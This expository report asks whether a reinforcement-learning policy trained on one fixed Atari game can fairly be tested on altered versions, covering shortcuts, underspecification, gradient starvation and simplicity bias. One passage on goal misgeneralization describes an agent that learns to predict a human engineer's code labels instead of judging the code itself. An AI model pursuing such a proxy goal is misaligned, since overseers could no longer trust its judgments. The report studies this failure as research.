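# Whether a policy trained on one fixed environment can be fairly tested on altered versions

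## The test, and the objection that it is unfair

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning adds a neural network, so the program can work from raw input such as the picture on a screen. For more than a decade, researchers have measured progress in the field largely on games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, and trained programs now outscore people on many of those games. The same programs often fail when someone changes the game slightly, even when the change makes it easier. Many researchers take these failures as evidence that the program never learned the game in the way its scores suggest. The objection is that the test is unfair, because a program trained on only one version of a game has no way to learn which of the game's features matter.

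### Agents, rewards and policies

The *agent* is the program that acts, and the *environment* is what it acts on, here a game. At each time step the agent receives an *observation* of the state of the game and chooses an *action*. The game moves on to a new state, and the agent gets back a number, the *reward*, which in Atari games comes from the score. The agent's goal is a high *return*, the sum of its rewards over time. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, write the return from time $t$ as

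$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $R$ is the reward at a given step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. It makes late rewards count for less than early ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a point that arrives a hundred steps later is worth a little over a third as much.

A *policy* is a rule that maps observations to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A *learning algorithm* is a procedure that produces a policy from experience. People often call either one an "agent", which is ambiguous when the game changes. Testing the agent on the new game could mean running the finished policy there, or running the learning algorithm again to produce a different policy. The dispute here is about testing the finished policy.

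DQN, short for deep Q-network, is one of the best-known learning algorithms, and it shows how experience turns into a policy. The network takes in the current observation and puts out one number per action, $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each move the agent stores what it saw, what it did, what reward came and what it saw next. Training draws random samples from this store. For each one it compares the old estimate with the reward that actually arrived plus the discounted value of the best next action,

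$$R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S_{t+1}, a')$$

and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the difference. The policy is then simple: nearly always take the action with the highest estimate. PPO, another widely used algorithm, skips this detour and adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, raising those of actions that turned out better than expected.

Both algorithms receive observations and rewards, but no description of the game or its goal. The robotics researcher Irpan (2018) writes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that, for algorithms of this kind, "anything that gives +1 reward is good", whatever the reason for the reward.

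### Training on a single game

Freeway is one of the simplest Atari games. A chicken must cross several lanes of traffic within a time limit. It scores a point each time it reaches the top of the screen, then starts again at the bottom. In the default version, a car that hits the chicken knocks it back one lane.

A typical training run on such a game lasts about 200 million frames. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is almost 39 days of continuous play, all in the same game. The network usually sees a shrunken greyscale picture, 84 pixels by 84, stacked with the few frames before it so that movement shows up. Experimenters add a little randomness, for instance by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action, so no two games run exactly alike. But the rules, layout and look of the game never vary. In this report, a *fixed environment* is one in which these three things stay the same.

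Experimenters have long then reported the policy's score on the same game. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call an environment used for both training and testing a "singleton". They contrast this custom with supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), where researchers routinely keep test data separate from training data. Irpan quotes a joke by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that deep reinforcement learning is popular because it is the only area of machine learning where it is "socially acceptable to train on the test set".

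### The zero-shot test

A *zero-shot test* freezes the finished policy and runs it on an altered version of the game, with zero practice attempts and no further training. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same criterion to separate zero-shot testing from transfer learning and meta-learning, which also involve a change between training and testing but allow the agent to play several episodes in the changed environment to adjust.

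Kirk and colleagues formalise this. A *context* $c$ is whatever determines the version of the game, such as the level number or the colour of the cars. Training uses contexts from a set $C_{train}$, testing uses contexts from a set $C_{test}$, and the test measures the policy's expected return on $C_{test}$. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range that the generator can produce. Most of the test levels are new, but they come from the same source as the training levels, and the learner can learn something about that source from 200 samples.

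For an Atari game in its default mode, $C_{train}$ has only one member, so every altered version had probability zero during training, however long training ran. A test on an altered version is therefore *out-of-distribution*, meaning that it uses situations the training process could not produce, or practically never did. Individual frames can still look familiar. A single frame of Freeway looks much the same whether the cars are moving or parked, but the network has practically never received a stack of frames in which no car has moved.

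Researchers have run this test using a toolkit called HackAtari. They stop all the cars, shift some of them to set positions, and send in a policy that learned on the normal road. Most of the standard agents they have tested score at or near zero, although the same agents cross the busy road about thirty times a game. This is surprising because "go up while avoiding cars", which Farebrother and colleagues describe as the policy that ought to work in every version of the game, ought to work here too.

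An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose that in training a certain car always reaches a certain spot just as the next lane clears. One policy moves the chicken forward when the lane is clear, and another moves it forward when the car reaches the spot. On the normal road, both policies move the chicken at the same moments and earn the same points. On the motionless road, the car never reaches the spot, so the second policy leaves the chicken at the kerb until time runs out. Its rule is a *shortcut*, a feature or rule that earns high reward in training but stops working when a correlation present in training is broken. Finding out what a real network relies on takes separate experiments, but this example has the structure that matters for the dispute.

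The pattern also appears outside Atari. Irpan recounts an experiment with a two-player mathematical game whose optimal play is known. The researchers made one player always play optimally, which in effect made it part of the environment, and trained the other player against it to a high level. The trained player did worse against an opponent that played less than optimally.

Very small differences between environments can disrupt a trained policy. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that experimenters can edit the rules directly. Agents learn the copies at about the same pace as the originals and find the same shortcuts in them. But the researchers did not aim for policies to carry over unchanged from the original to the copy, because minor implementation details or a different random number generator already prevent it.

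### The objection, step by step

Students often complain that an exam covered something that was not in the course. The same objection can be made to testing a policy on altered versions of the one environment it was trained on.

1. In one fixed environment, many different policies earn the same return.
2. So the training data do not single out the intended policy.
3. So a learner that settles on a shortcut makes no error.
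4. A test is fair only if the test-taker could have known the right answer.
5. So a test on an altered version is unfair.

This argument is a reconstruction, and none of the researchers named here defends all of it. Irpan comes closest. He writes that a DQN trained on one Atari game will not generalise to other games "because it hasn't been trained that way", and that people usually do not expect it to. This resembles steps 3 and 4, but Irpan is writing about entirely different games, where even a person would have to learn new rules, and he does not call any test unfair. He counts the narrowness of trained policies among the problems with deep reinforcement learning.

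The survey by Kirk and colleagues makes a more technical argument similar to steps 1 and 2. They argue that improving generalisation without further assumptions is "inherently underspecified", because a method that helps with one kind of change may hurt with another. They add that it is easy to construct families of environments in which no learner could cope with a new context unless it already knew a good deal about that context. But their conclusion is very different from step 5. They want researchers to state which kinds of change a policy should handle, and then test for those.

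The objection looks plainly right for some alterations. Delfosse and colleagues mention that their software can turn a game's bonuses into penalties. If nothing on the screen marks the change, a frozen policy will keep collecting the bonuses, as it should given everything it has observed, and its score will fall. It would be odd to conclude that it had misunderstood the original game. The motionless road is different because the aim of the game and the way to score haven't changed, and "go up while avoiding cars" still works. Whether the objection applies there too depends on its premises, which are of different kinds. Step 1 is a claim about particular games and can be checked. Step 2 concerns what the data determine, which may be less than the data and the learning algorithm determine together. Step 3 depends on what counts as an "error". The shortcut isn't penalized by the measure used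 in training, but someone who wanted an agent that can cross roads may have another measure in mind. Step 4 is a principle about fairness taken from examining people, who can be wronged by a bad exam. The next sections examine these premises in turn.

### The opposing view

The argument for testing on altered versions is that a policy that had grasped the game would survive harmless changes to it. *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), from the robotics and AI company Vicarious, is an early and blunt statement of this argument. The company's researchers used A3C, then a leading algorithm, to train an agent on Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent reached expert scores but could not cope when they raised the paddle a little or added an extra wall. They wrote that an agent that had learned how cause and effect work in the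 game "should have no trouble adapting".

Delfosse and colleagues reason in much the same way nine years later, with a larger set of games. They trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them zero-shot on altered versions, some with new colours and some with changed rules. Scores mostly fell and rarely improved. The researchers treat a fall as a sign that the policy relies on "brittle heuristics" tied to one configuration of the game. Their software can also change the rewards, so this interpretation is better justified for some alterations than for others.

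Defenders of the test accept that training on one environment leaves much undetermined, and they see this as a reason to test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that an agent can overfit to a map layout or even to a bug in the simulator, and that fixed training environments make generalisation hard to measure. It recommends holding back whole scenarios for the final test.

Results from Vicarious's own system, the Schema Network, bear on the objection more directly than the failures do. It learned from the standard version of Breakout alone and still scored well on the altered ones. In the company's version of Space Invaders, where the maximum is 50 points, raising the player's protective bunkers by 3% lowered the A3C agent's average score from 44.2 to 34.5, with a wide spread between games. The Schema Network's score fell only from 46.5 to 45.4. So training on a single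 version can produce a policy that holds up under at least some changes.

A defender of the objection can reply that part of what the test measures was built into the Schema Network before training began. It received a list of the objects on the screen instead of pixels, and its designers had built it to look for rules about how objects affect one another. Vicarious reports that giving A3C the same kind of object list improved its generalisation only slightly, which suggests that most of the difference lay in how the two systems learn. How A3C learns was outside the agent's control, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that excuses the policy or counts against the algorithm that produced it.

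## How one fixed environment leaves the relevant feature undecided

The objection starts from the claim that many different policies earn the same return in one fixed environment. This follows from the definition of return when the policies differ only in situations that never come up. The definition doesn't settle whether policies with really different rules also earn the same return in real games, which researchers have examined most closely in Pong.

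### Return depends only on visited states

Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the training environment. It is a sum over states:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the average reward for doing so. The weight $d_\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. If the policy never reaches $s$, the weight is zero, and what the policy would have done there does not affect the sum.

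Changing the policy's behaviour only in unvisited states cannot change which states it visits. The game sets the opening state, and each later state depends on what the policy does in the states before it. If a second policy makes the same choices in every state that the first one visits, the two play the same games with the same probabilities, so their returns are equal.

The *tied set* contains every policy whose training return comes within some small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's:

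$$\Pi_{tie} = \{\pi : J_{train}(\pi) \geq J_{train}(\pi^*) - \varepsilon\}$$

Even with $\varepsilon = 0$, where ties are exact, the set is usually very large. If there are $n$ states that a good policy never reaches and $|A|$ possible actions, there are $|A|^n$ ways to choose its actions in those states, all with the same return. With six actions and a hundred unvisited states, this number has 78 digits. Policies can also tie while acting differently in states they do visit, if the difference does not affect the return.

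Training covers more of the game than the finished policy encounters. The agent plays badly at first and takes some random actions to explore, so its training data includes mistakes that the finished policy avoids, and those mistakes help shape the network.

### A toy version of Pong

In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen move up and down to hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The toy version reduces this to a single decision. The ball comes towards the agent either high or low, and the opponent's paddle is also either high or low. The agent moves up or down and earns a point if it meets the ball. In training, the opponent's paddle is always level with the ball, so only two of the four combinations of ball and paddle positions occur.

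| Ball | Opponent's paddle | Occurs in training? | "Follow the ball" | "Follow the paddle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | Up | Up |
| Low | Low | Yes | Down | Down |
| High | Low | No | Up (scores) | Down (misses) |
| Low | High | No | Down (scores) | Up (misses) |

Both rules earn every available point in training. On the two mismatched cases, the ball-follower still earns every point and the paddle-follower earns none. The policies "up if either one is high" and "up only if both are high" also earn every point in training, and each gets one of the mismatched cases right. Longer training wouldn't distinguish these four policies, because it would only repeat the first two rows.

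Even a better learner could not tell from the training record alone which feature matters. A second game could show the same pictures but award points for matching the opponent's paddle, with the ball irrelevant. If the ball and that paddle are always at the same height in training, both games produce exactly the same record. A learner that relies only on the record will therefore act the same way in both games, and when the heights differ, its actions will be wrong in one game or the other. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this kind of pairing by averaging over all possible tasks. To prefer the ball, the learner needs something that is not in the record, such as a built-in expectation that objects matter most when they are about to touch the agent.

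### What agents learned in the real game

The computer-controlled opponent in Atari's Pong moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered, partly by accident, how this affects learning. They had built agents called SCoBots, which choose their actions in stages that a person can read. A SCoBot takes a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and feeds these into a decision tree that picks the action. On Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

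This led the researchers to look at the opponent again, and they noticed that it tracks the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%.

An ordinary deep network has no decision tree to read, so the researchers altered the game instead. In a version called NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. SCoBots and deep networks that had learned the normal game both dropped to about the level of random play. This result alone is a little ambiguous, since a missing paddle makes the whole picture unfamiliar and could disrupt a network's play for other reasons.

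The LazyEnemy version of Pong leaves everything visible, but the opponent stands still after hitting the ball until the agent has returned it. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) creates this version by changing values in the console's memory while the game runs, because the game's source code is not public. While the ball travels towards the agent, the software keeps writing the opponent's old paddle position back into memory, which produces the mismatched rows of the toy table. PPO agents trained on normal Pong averaged 16.0 there and −12.6 on LazyEnemy, where the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy reached 18.1 on it, so the screen still contains the information an agent needs to win.

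Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with more algorithms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. MDQN, i-DQN and C51 are later variants of DQN, and IMPALA is designed for training on many machines at once. The last row is for a PPO agent whose input shows only the objects, with the background blanked out.

| Agent, trained on normal Pong | Score on Pong | Score on LazyEnemy |
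|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |

A score of −15 means losing by roughly 21 points to 6. That is a collapse, but random play scores even lower, at about −20. The networks probably also use some information from the ball, and "follow the paddle" is a simplification of what they do.

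Before these tests, researchers usually checked a network's reasons with an importance map, which shades the parts of the picture that most affect its choice. For deep agents playing Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope if the agent understood the game. Delfosse and colleagues point out that such a map shows that an object matters but not why. For example, a network might take its timing from the ball's horizontal position and its target height from the opponent's paddle, and the map would still highlight the same three objects.

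### How close is the tie in practice?

In the toy example, the ball and the opponent's paddle are always level. In the real game the paddle lags a little, so the training data might favour following the ball over following the paddle. How much depends on whether a policy that follows the paddle ever loses points because of the lag.

Measurements in the SCoBots paper allow a rough calculation. The paddles' vertical positions range over about 156 pixels. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, a 99.6% correlation between its height and the opponent's paddle position means that the paddle predicts the ball's height with a typical error of about four pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that copied the opponent would still reach the ball most of the time. Winning points takes more precision, because the opponent easily returns flat shots. To beat it, the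 agent has to hit the ball with the outer three pixels at either end of its paddle, which sends the ball off at a steep angle. An error of four pixels would spoil many of these shots, so following the ball should earn somewhat more than following the opponent's paddle, and the two strategies are not exactly tied.

The figures have weaknesses, though. The correlation comes from a random agent and covers every phase of play, while an agent that follows the opponent's paddle loses points only through errors that occur as the ball approaches. A good agent wins about twenty points a game, and each time the ball has got past the opponent's paddle, so the ball and that paddle are clearly separated. But the ball is then flying away from the agent, whose own position no longer affects the point. When the ball comes back towards the agent, the opponent has just hit it, so the ball and the opponent's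 paddle start out level. The delay is also fairly regular, and a network that receives several frames at once could correct for it from the paddle's movement.

The paddle is also easier to locate from frame to frame than the ball, which the game draws with a flicker. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this is why their agents preferred the paddle. The flicker matters less where experimenters merge successive frames to remove it, as many do.

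Suppose we change the toy so that the opponent's paddle is at the wrong height in one training round out of a hundred. Over a hundred rounds, the ball-follower earns 100 points and the paddle-follower 99, a near-tie. The imaginary second game, in which only the paddle matters, now produces a different record, so the data are enough to identify the right rule. Strictly speaking, step 2 of the objection is false in this case. But all the evidence comes from one round in a hundred, and a learning algorithm may make little use of it.

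The results of two training changes in the SCoBots experiments are consistent with this explanation. First, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting agents played both normal Pong and NoEnemy. Second, they added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball. With this addition, a slight error in the paddle's height lowers the reward a little at every step, whereas under the normal rules it lowers the reward only if it loses a point, maybe many steps later. Agents trained with the added reward did not rely on the opponent.

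The test scores give more direct evidence that agents can tie in the training game. PPO and PPO with object masks both score 18 on normal Pong, but they are 27 points apart on LazyEnemy. The match is even closer in Freeway, where Blüml and colleagues report that i-DQN and IMPALA both average 33 crossings on the normal road, with almost no variation. With the cars stopped, i-DQN makes 0 crossings and IMPALA makes 35. Anyone looking only at the training game would have had no reason to choose between them.

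IMPALA's result in the first version does not show that it had learned the intended rule for crossing roads. In another version, which stops the cars at the edge, IMPALA falls to 11 crossings, while MDQN rises from almost none to 40. The tied policies differ in more than one way, and a single alteration reveals only some of the differences.

So step 1 holds in these two games, provided that "the same return" means "nearly the same return". The results also count against a stronger claim that defenders of the objection might make, that one fixed environment forces the learner into the shortcut. In Pong at least, some agents trained only on the normal game coped with the lazy opponent.

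### When memorising the moves is enough

In the extreme case, an agent can win a game without looking at the screen. The Atari console had no source of randomness, and neither did the software that researchers use to run its games. Each game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick movements always leads to the same result. A policy then visits just one sequence of states, and its return depends only on that sequence, so an agent that memorizes a good list of moves can score as well as one that understands the game.

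*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) uses an algorithm called the Brute to show how well an agent can score in a fixed environment without learning that similar screens call for similar actions. The Brute keeps a tree of every history it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. After 50 million frames it scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix (6,909 against 3,501) and on Space Invaders (1,432 against 673). It did worse than DQN on three other games, including Freeway, where it managed barely one crossing against DQN's 32. In an earlier comparison under a different procedure, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

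The remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed is the now-standard practice of sometimes repeating the agent's previous action, which they call *sticky actions*:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent has just chosen, $A_t$ is the action the game carries out, and $\varsigma$ is usually 0.25. One action in four is therefore delayed, and one in sixteen is delayed by at least two steps if the agent keeps choosing it. After a few delays, the game is no longer in the state for which the next memorised move was right. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 on Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 on Space Invaders. DQN's scores hardly changed, at 3,123 on Asterix and 687 on Space Invaders.

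Researchers had tried other ways to make the games less predictable. One was to begin each game with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing, but the rest of the game is as predictable as before, and in Freeway the pause has no effect at all. Another was to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, which can be unfair in a game like Q*bert, where one wrong hop sends the player off a pyramid. With sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, so a careful agent can protect itself by doing nothing just before it reaches the edge.

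The randomness gives positive weight, in the sum over states, to many states that a memorised game would never pass through. A policy now has to act well in all of them, which removes the memorised sequence from the tied set. "Follow the paddle" is still in the set, because the opponent keeps tracking the ball even when the agent's actions are repeated. The Pong agents in both the SCoBots experiments and the larger comparison trained with a 25% chance of repeated actions, and most of them still learned the shortcut.

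A fixed layout can make the picture unnecessary even where a memorised sequence would fail. In *Human-level but not human-like*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested a deep reinforcement learning algorithm on a game in which only the agent moves. The algorithm solved the game faster when it received only its own location and no picture. If a ladder never moves, "climb at this spot" works every time, and a policy that recognises ladders has no advantage. The researchers attribute the result to the algorithm's lack of prior knowledge about what pictures show, which makes the picture a hindrance at first. The result shows that the picture contained nothing the agent needed, but because it concerns the speed of learning, it doesn't show that agents given a picture ignore it.

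### Formal results on single environments

Statisticians face the same problem when they try to learn causes from data. *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) proposes a method that relies on data from several environments. The method assumes that if a set of variables contains all the direct causes of an outcome, the relationship between those variables and the outcome is the same in every environment. It tests every possible set of variables, rejects those whose relationship with the outcome changes, and reports only the variables that appear in all the remaining sets.

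With only one environment, the method rejects no set of variables, because there is no second environment in which a relationship could have changed. The empty set is therefore accepted too, so no variable belongs to every accepted set, and the method identifies no causes.

Adding a second environment to the toy example shows what was missing. The task in both is to predict the correct move. In the original environment, the ball comes in high half the time. In the new one, it comes in high eight times out of ten, and the opponent's paddle stays low.

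- The empty set fails, because "up" is correct 50% of the time in the original environment and 80% in the new one.
- The paddle alone fails. When it was low, the correct move used to be "down" every time, and now it is usually "up".
- The ball alone passes, since a high ball means "up" in both.
- The ball and the paddle together pass as well, because the only combination that occurs in both environments, with both low, means "down" each time.

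The ball is the only variable in both sets that pass, so the method returns the ball. The new environment had to change how often the ball comes in high as well as freeze the paddle. If it had only frozen the paddle, the empty set would have passed too, and the method would again have returned nothing.

The number of environments needed can grow with the number of misleading features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a related method, which looks for features on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. They showed that in a simplified linear model with $d$ dimensions of misleading features, the method needs more than $d$ environments. With $d$ or fewer, there is a solution that still uses misleading features, meets the method's requirement and fits the training data better than the intended solution.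 This result is for one method in one simplified model, so it can't be used to work out how many versions of Freeway an agent needs, but it does suggest that adding a single altered version to the training may not be enough.

Both results concern methods that assume little beyond stability across environments. Other methods infer causes from one environment by making stronger assumptions, such as assumptions about the shape of the random noise. In the toy example with perfect matching, however, no method could succeed without outside assumptions, as the comparison with the second game shows.

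Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe the problem in terms of goals. Their paper is about training AI systems to report honestly what they know, but its definitions are general. Take a training objective $U$, a rival objective $\tilde{U}$ and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of conditions available for training. There is *goal-environment ambiguity* between the two objectives if they have exactly the same optimal policies under every training condition:

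$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

In the toy example, $U$ could be "meet the ball" and $\tilde{U}$ "match the opponent's paddle". Under the one training condition, the same four policies are optimal for both. The two objectives *substantially diverge* if, in some other condition, every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly on $U$. The mismatched cases provide such a condition. The best-known game with this ambiguity is CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The paper's own example is an agent that learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the agent may learn to predict what the engineer would say rather than to judge the code, and the two differ only on bugs too subtle for the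 engineer to spot.

Their lemma concerns a way of training that may produce any agent that is fully capable under the training conditions. If those conditions are ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, the training may produce an agent that pursues the other objective under other conditions. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one the training reward was meant to teach.

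The lemma supports step 2 of the objection, but less strongly than it may seem to. It establishes only that training "may" produce such an agent and gives no probability. It also assumes a training method with no bias toward any of the capable agents, whereas real learning algorithms are strongly biased toward some of them. And it requires the two objectives to share all their optimal policies, which is not quite true in real Pong if a paddle-follower loses any points because of the opponent's lag.

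As Friedl and colleagues summarise a result by Richens and Everitt (2024), an agent that acts optimally under every shift in its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. The result takes the agent's objective as given, so it does not rule out a well-informed agent with the wrong goal. "Agent" here also means something that can supply a new policy for each shift, which a frozen policy cannot do. The inference to causal knowledge depends on success under many shifts, which a high score in one fixed environment does not establish.

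### Ties that an agent can break for itself

Unlike a statistician with a finished dataset, a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so it can sometimes separate two correlated features by acting differently. Whether it can depends on where the correlation comes from.

Some correlations come from the agent's own habits. Suppose an agent in a maze game always clears the left half before the right. Whenever it is in the right half, the left half is empty, so the network may come to use the empty left half as a cue for what to do next, even though the game's rules don't require that order. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this *policy confounding* and shows, in theory and in experiments, that agents pick up such false cues by following certain trajectories and then fail when something forces them off those trajectories. *Breaking Habits* (2025) separates this kind of failure, which can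 occur in the unaltered environment, from failures caused by changes to the rewards, observations or rules. In the maze, occasionally starting the agent on the right would break the correlation. The memorised Atari sequence is similar, since any unplanned move takes the game into states that the sequence does not fit.

Other correlations are built into the environment. In Freeway, the chicken's actions don't affect the traffic, so no amount of exploring will show the agent a motionless road. The agent also can't change the cars' colour to find out whether it matters. In Pong, the agent has some influence over how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball, since a steep shot briefly separates them. But the scripted opponent soon catches up, and no shot makes it stand still while the ball comes back.

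A state is reachable if at least one policy could get to it from the normal start. If two policies differ only in unreachable states, no experience in that environment can distinguish them. If they differ in a reachable state that good play avoids, exploration can provide the missing evidence, but the agent has to visit that state during training, and the algorithm has to learn something from the visit even though the finished policy's return will not depend on it.

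The objection is therefore much stronger for some failures than for others. If a policy fails after starting from an unusual but reachable position, the training environment could have provided the relevant experience, and the way the algorithm explored partly explains the failure. But training could never have included stopped cars or a frozen opponent, so what the policy does in those situations depends on how the algorithm generalizes.

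## How training settles on one of the solutions that fit

A training run produces one policy, even when a huge number of policies fit the training data equally well. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning algorithm prefer one of the solutions that fit its data over another. "Bias" here doesn't imply a fault, since a learner with no inductive bias would have no reason to prefer any action in a situation it hadn't seen before.

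*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how quickly an infected person infects others and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this rate, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$. The researchers fitted the model by *gradient descent*, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the direction that most reduces the error. The adjustments stop once the error is gone, so the values it settles on depend on the starting guess. Different starting guesses for $D$ produced models that fitted the early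 cases equally well, but their forecasts of the number of infections at the peak could differ by orders of magnitude.

Neural networks also learn by gradient descent, but with millions of adjustable numbers (the weights) instead of two. The solution they reach depends on their starting point and several other choices.

### What can break a tie

The input encoding determines which features a network can use and how easily it learns them. An agent that receives greyscale pictures cannot tell a red car from a green one of the same brightness. In the Pong comparison by Blüml and colleagues, blanking out the background was enough for PPO to cope with the lazy opponent.

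A network's architecture, the way its parts connect, also affects which solution training settles on. Most networks that learn from pictures are *convolutional*, which means they apply the same small filters at every position. A filter that detects a ball in one corner will detect it anywhere else, so these networks learn rules about objects more easily than networks with separate weights for every pixel.

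*SimBa* (2024) proposes a way to compare how strongly different architectures favour simple solutions in deep reinforcement learning. The method fills a network $f$ with random weights $\theta$, measures the complexity $c$ of the function that the network then computes, and averages the inverse over many random draws:

$$s(f) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{c(f_\theta)}\right]$$

A high score means the untrained network tends to compute simple functions. Earlier studies found that such networks also tend to compute simpler functions after training. Comparing the trained networks would be more direct, but in reinforcement learning the training data change with the policy, which makes that comparison noisy.

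The *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines the initial weights and usually also the order of the levels and the agent's exploratory moves. Two runs that differ only in their seed can therefore end at different solutions that fit the training environment equally well.

Gradient descent has a bias of its own, towards features that it can learn quickly.

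### How one feature crowds out another

In the toy version of Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are always at the same height during training. Suppose a very simple learner scores the correct move by adding up a contribution from each feature:

$$z = w_p s_p + w_b s_b$$

Here $s_p$ and $s_b$ are the strengths of the paddle and ball signals in the input, and $w_p$ and $w_b$ are weights that start at zero. The learner makes the correct move with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If it learns from examples of correct moves, each step of gradient descent increases a weight by

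$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, s_i\, (1-p)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The factor $1-p$ is the error that remains, and both features share it.

If the paddle's signal has strength 3 and the ball's has strength 1, the paddle's weight grows three times as fast. Each unit of that weight also adds three times as much to the score, so the paddle supplies nine tenths of the score. As the score rises, $1-p$ shrinks towards zero and both weights almost stop growing. After 10,000 steps of size 0.1, the score is about 9.2, of which the ball supplies 0.9. If the ball had been the only feature, it would have supplied 6.9 after the same training.

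When the correlation is broken, with the ball high and the paddle low, the paddle's contribution outweighs the ball's by 7.4, and the learner follows the ball less than once in a thousand times. A learner trained on the ball alone would follow it about 999 times in a thousand. The ball was informative throughout training, but the learner's reliance on the paddle had already removed most of the error from which it could have learned to use the ball.

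This effect is called *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The paper considers one feature that appears in every example of a class and another that appears in only some. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Gradient starvation could slow a policy's learning about the flickering ball in Atari's Pong when experimenters don't merge frames.

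*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$, and let $z_j^*$ be the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening one feature leaves the network less responsive to the other. The researchers prove that this happens under certain conditions when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples. They also demonstrate it with two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, another optimiser and standard remedies such as dropout did not restore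 the curved boundary. The researchers note that starvation can also help when the dominant feature is reliable, because it keeps a network from fitting minor ones.

The proof covers classification in very wide networks, not reinforcement learning. But PPO's updates contain a similar shared factor, which shrinks as the probability of the rewarded action approaches 1, so something like the toy calculation probably applies to PPO too. Reinforcement learning is more complicated because a feature the policy relies on early in training also influences which situations the agent visits next.

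### How strong the preference for simple features can be

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a picture dataset with the same structure as the toy table. Each picture had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, and four standard image networks trained on the joined pictures reached 100%. To find out which half these four networks used, the researchers randomly shuffled each half among the pictures. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on the networks' outputs, while shuffling the digits scrambled the outputs.

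This preference for the simplest feature is called *simplicity bias*. In Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, a feature counts as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature. One simple feature was enough to make a network ignore 249 complex ones, even though any one of those could have separated the classes by itself.

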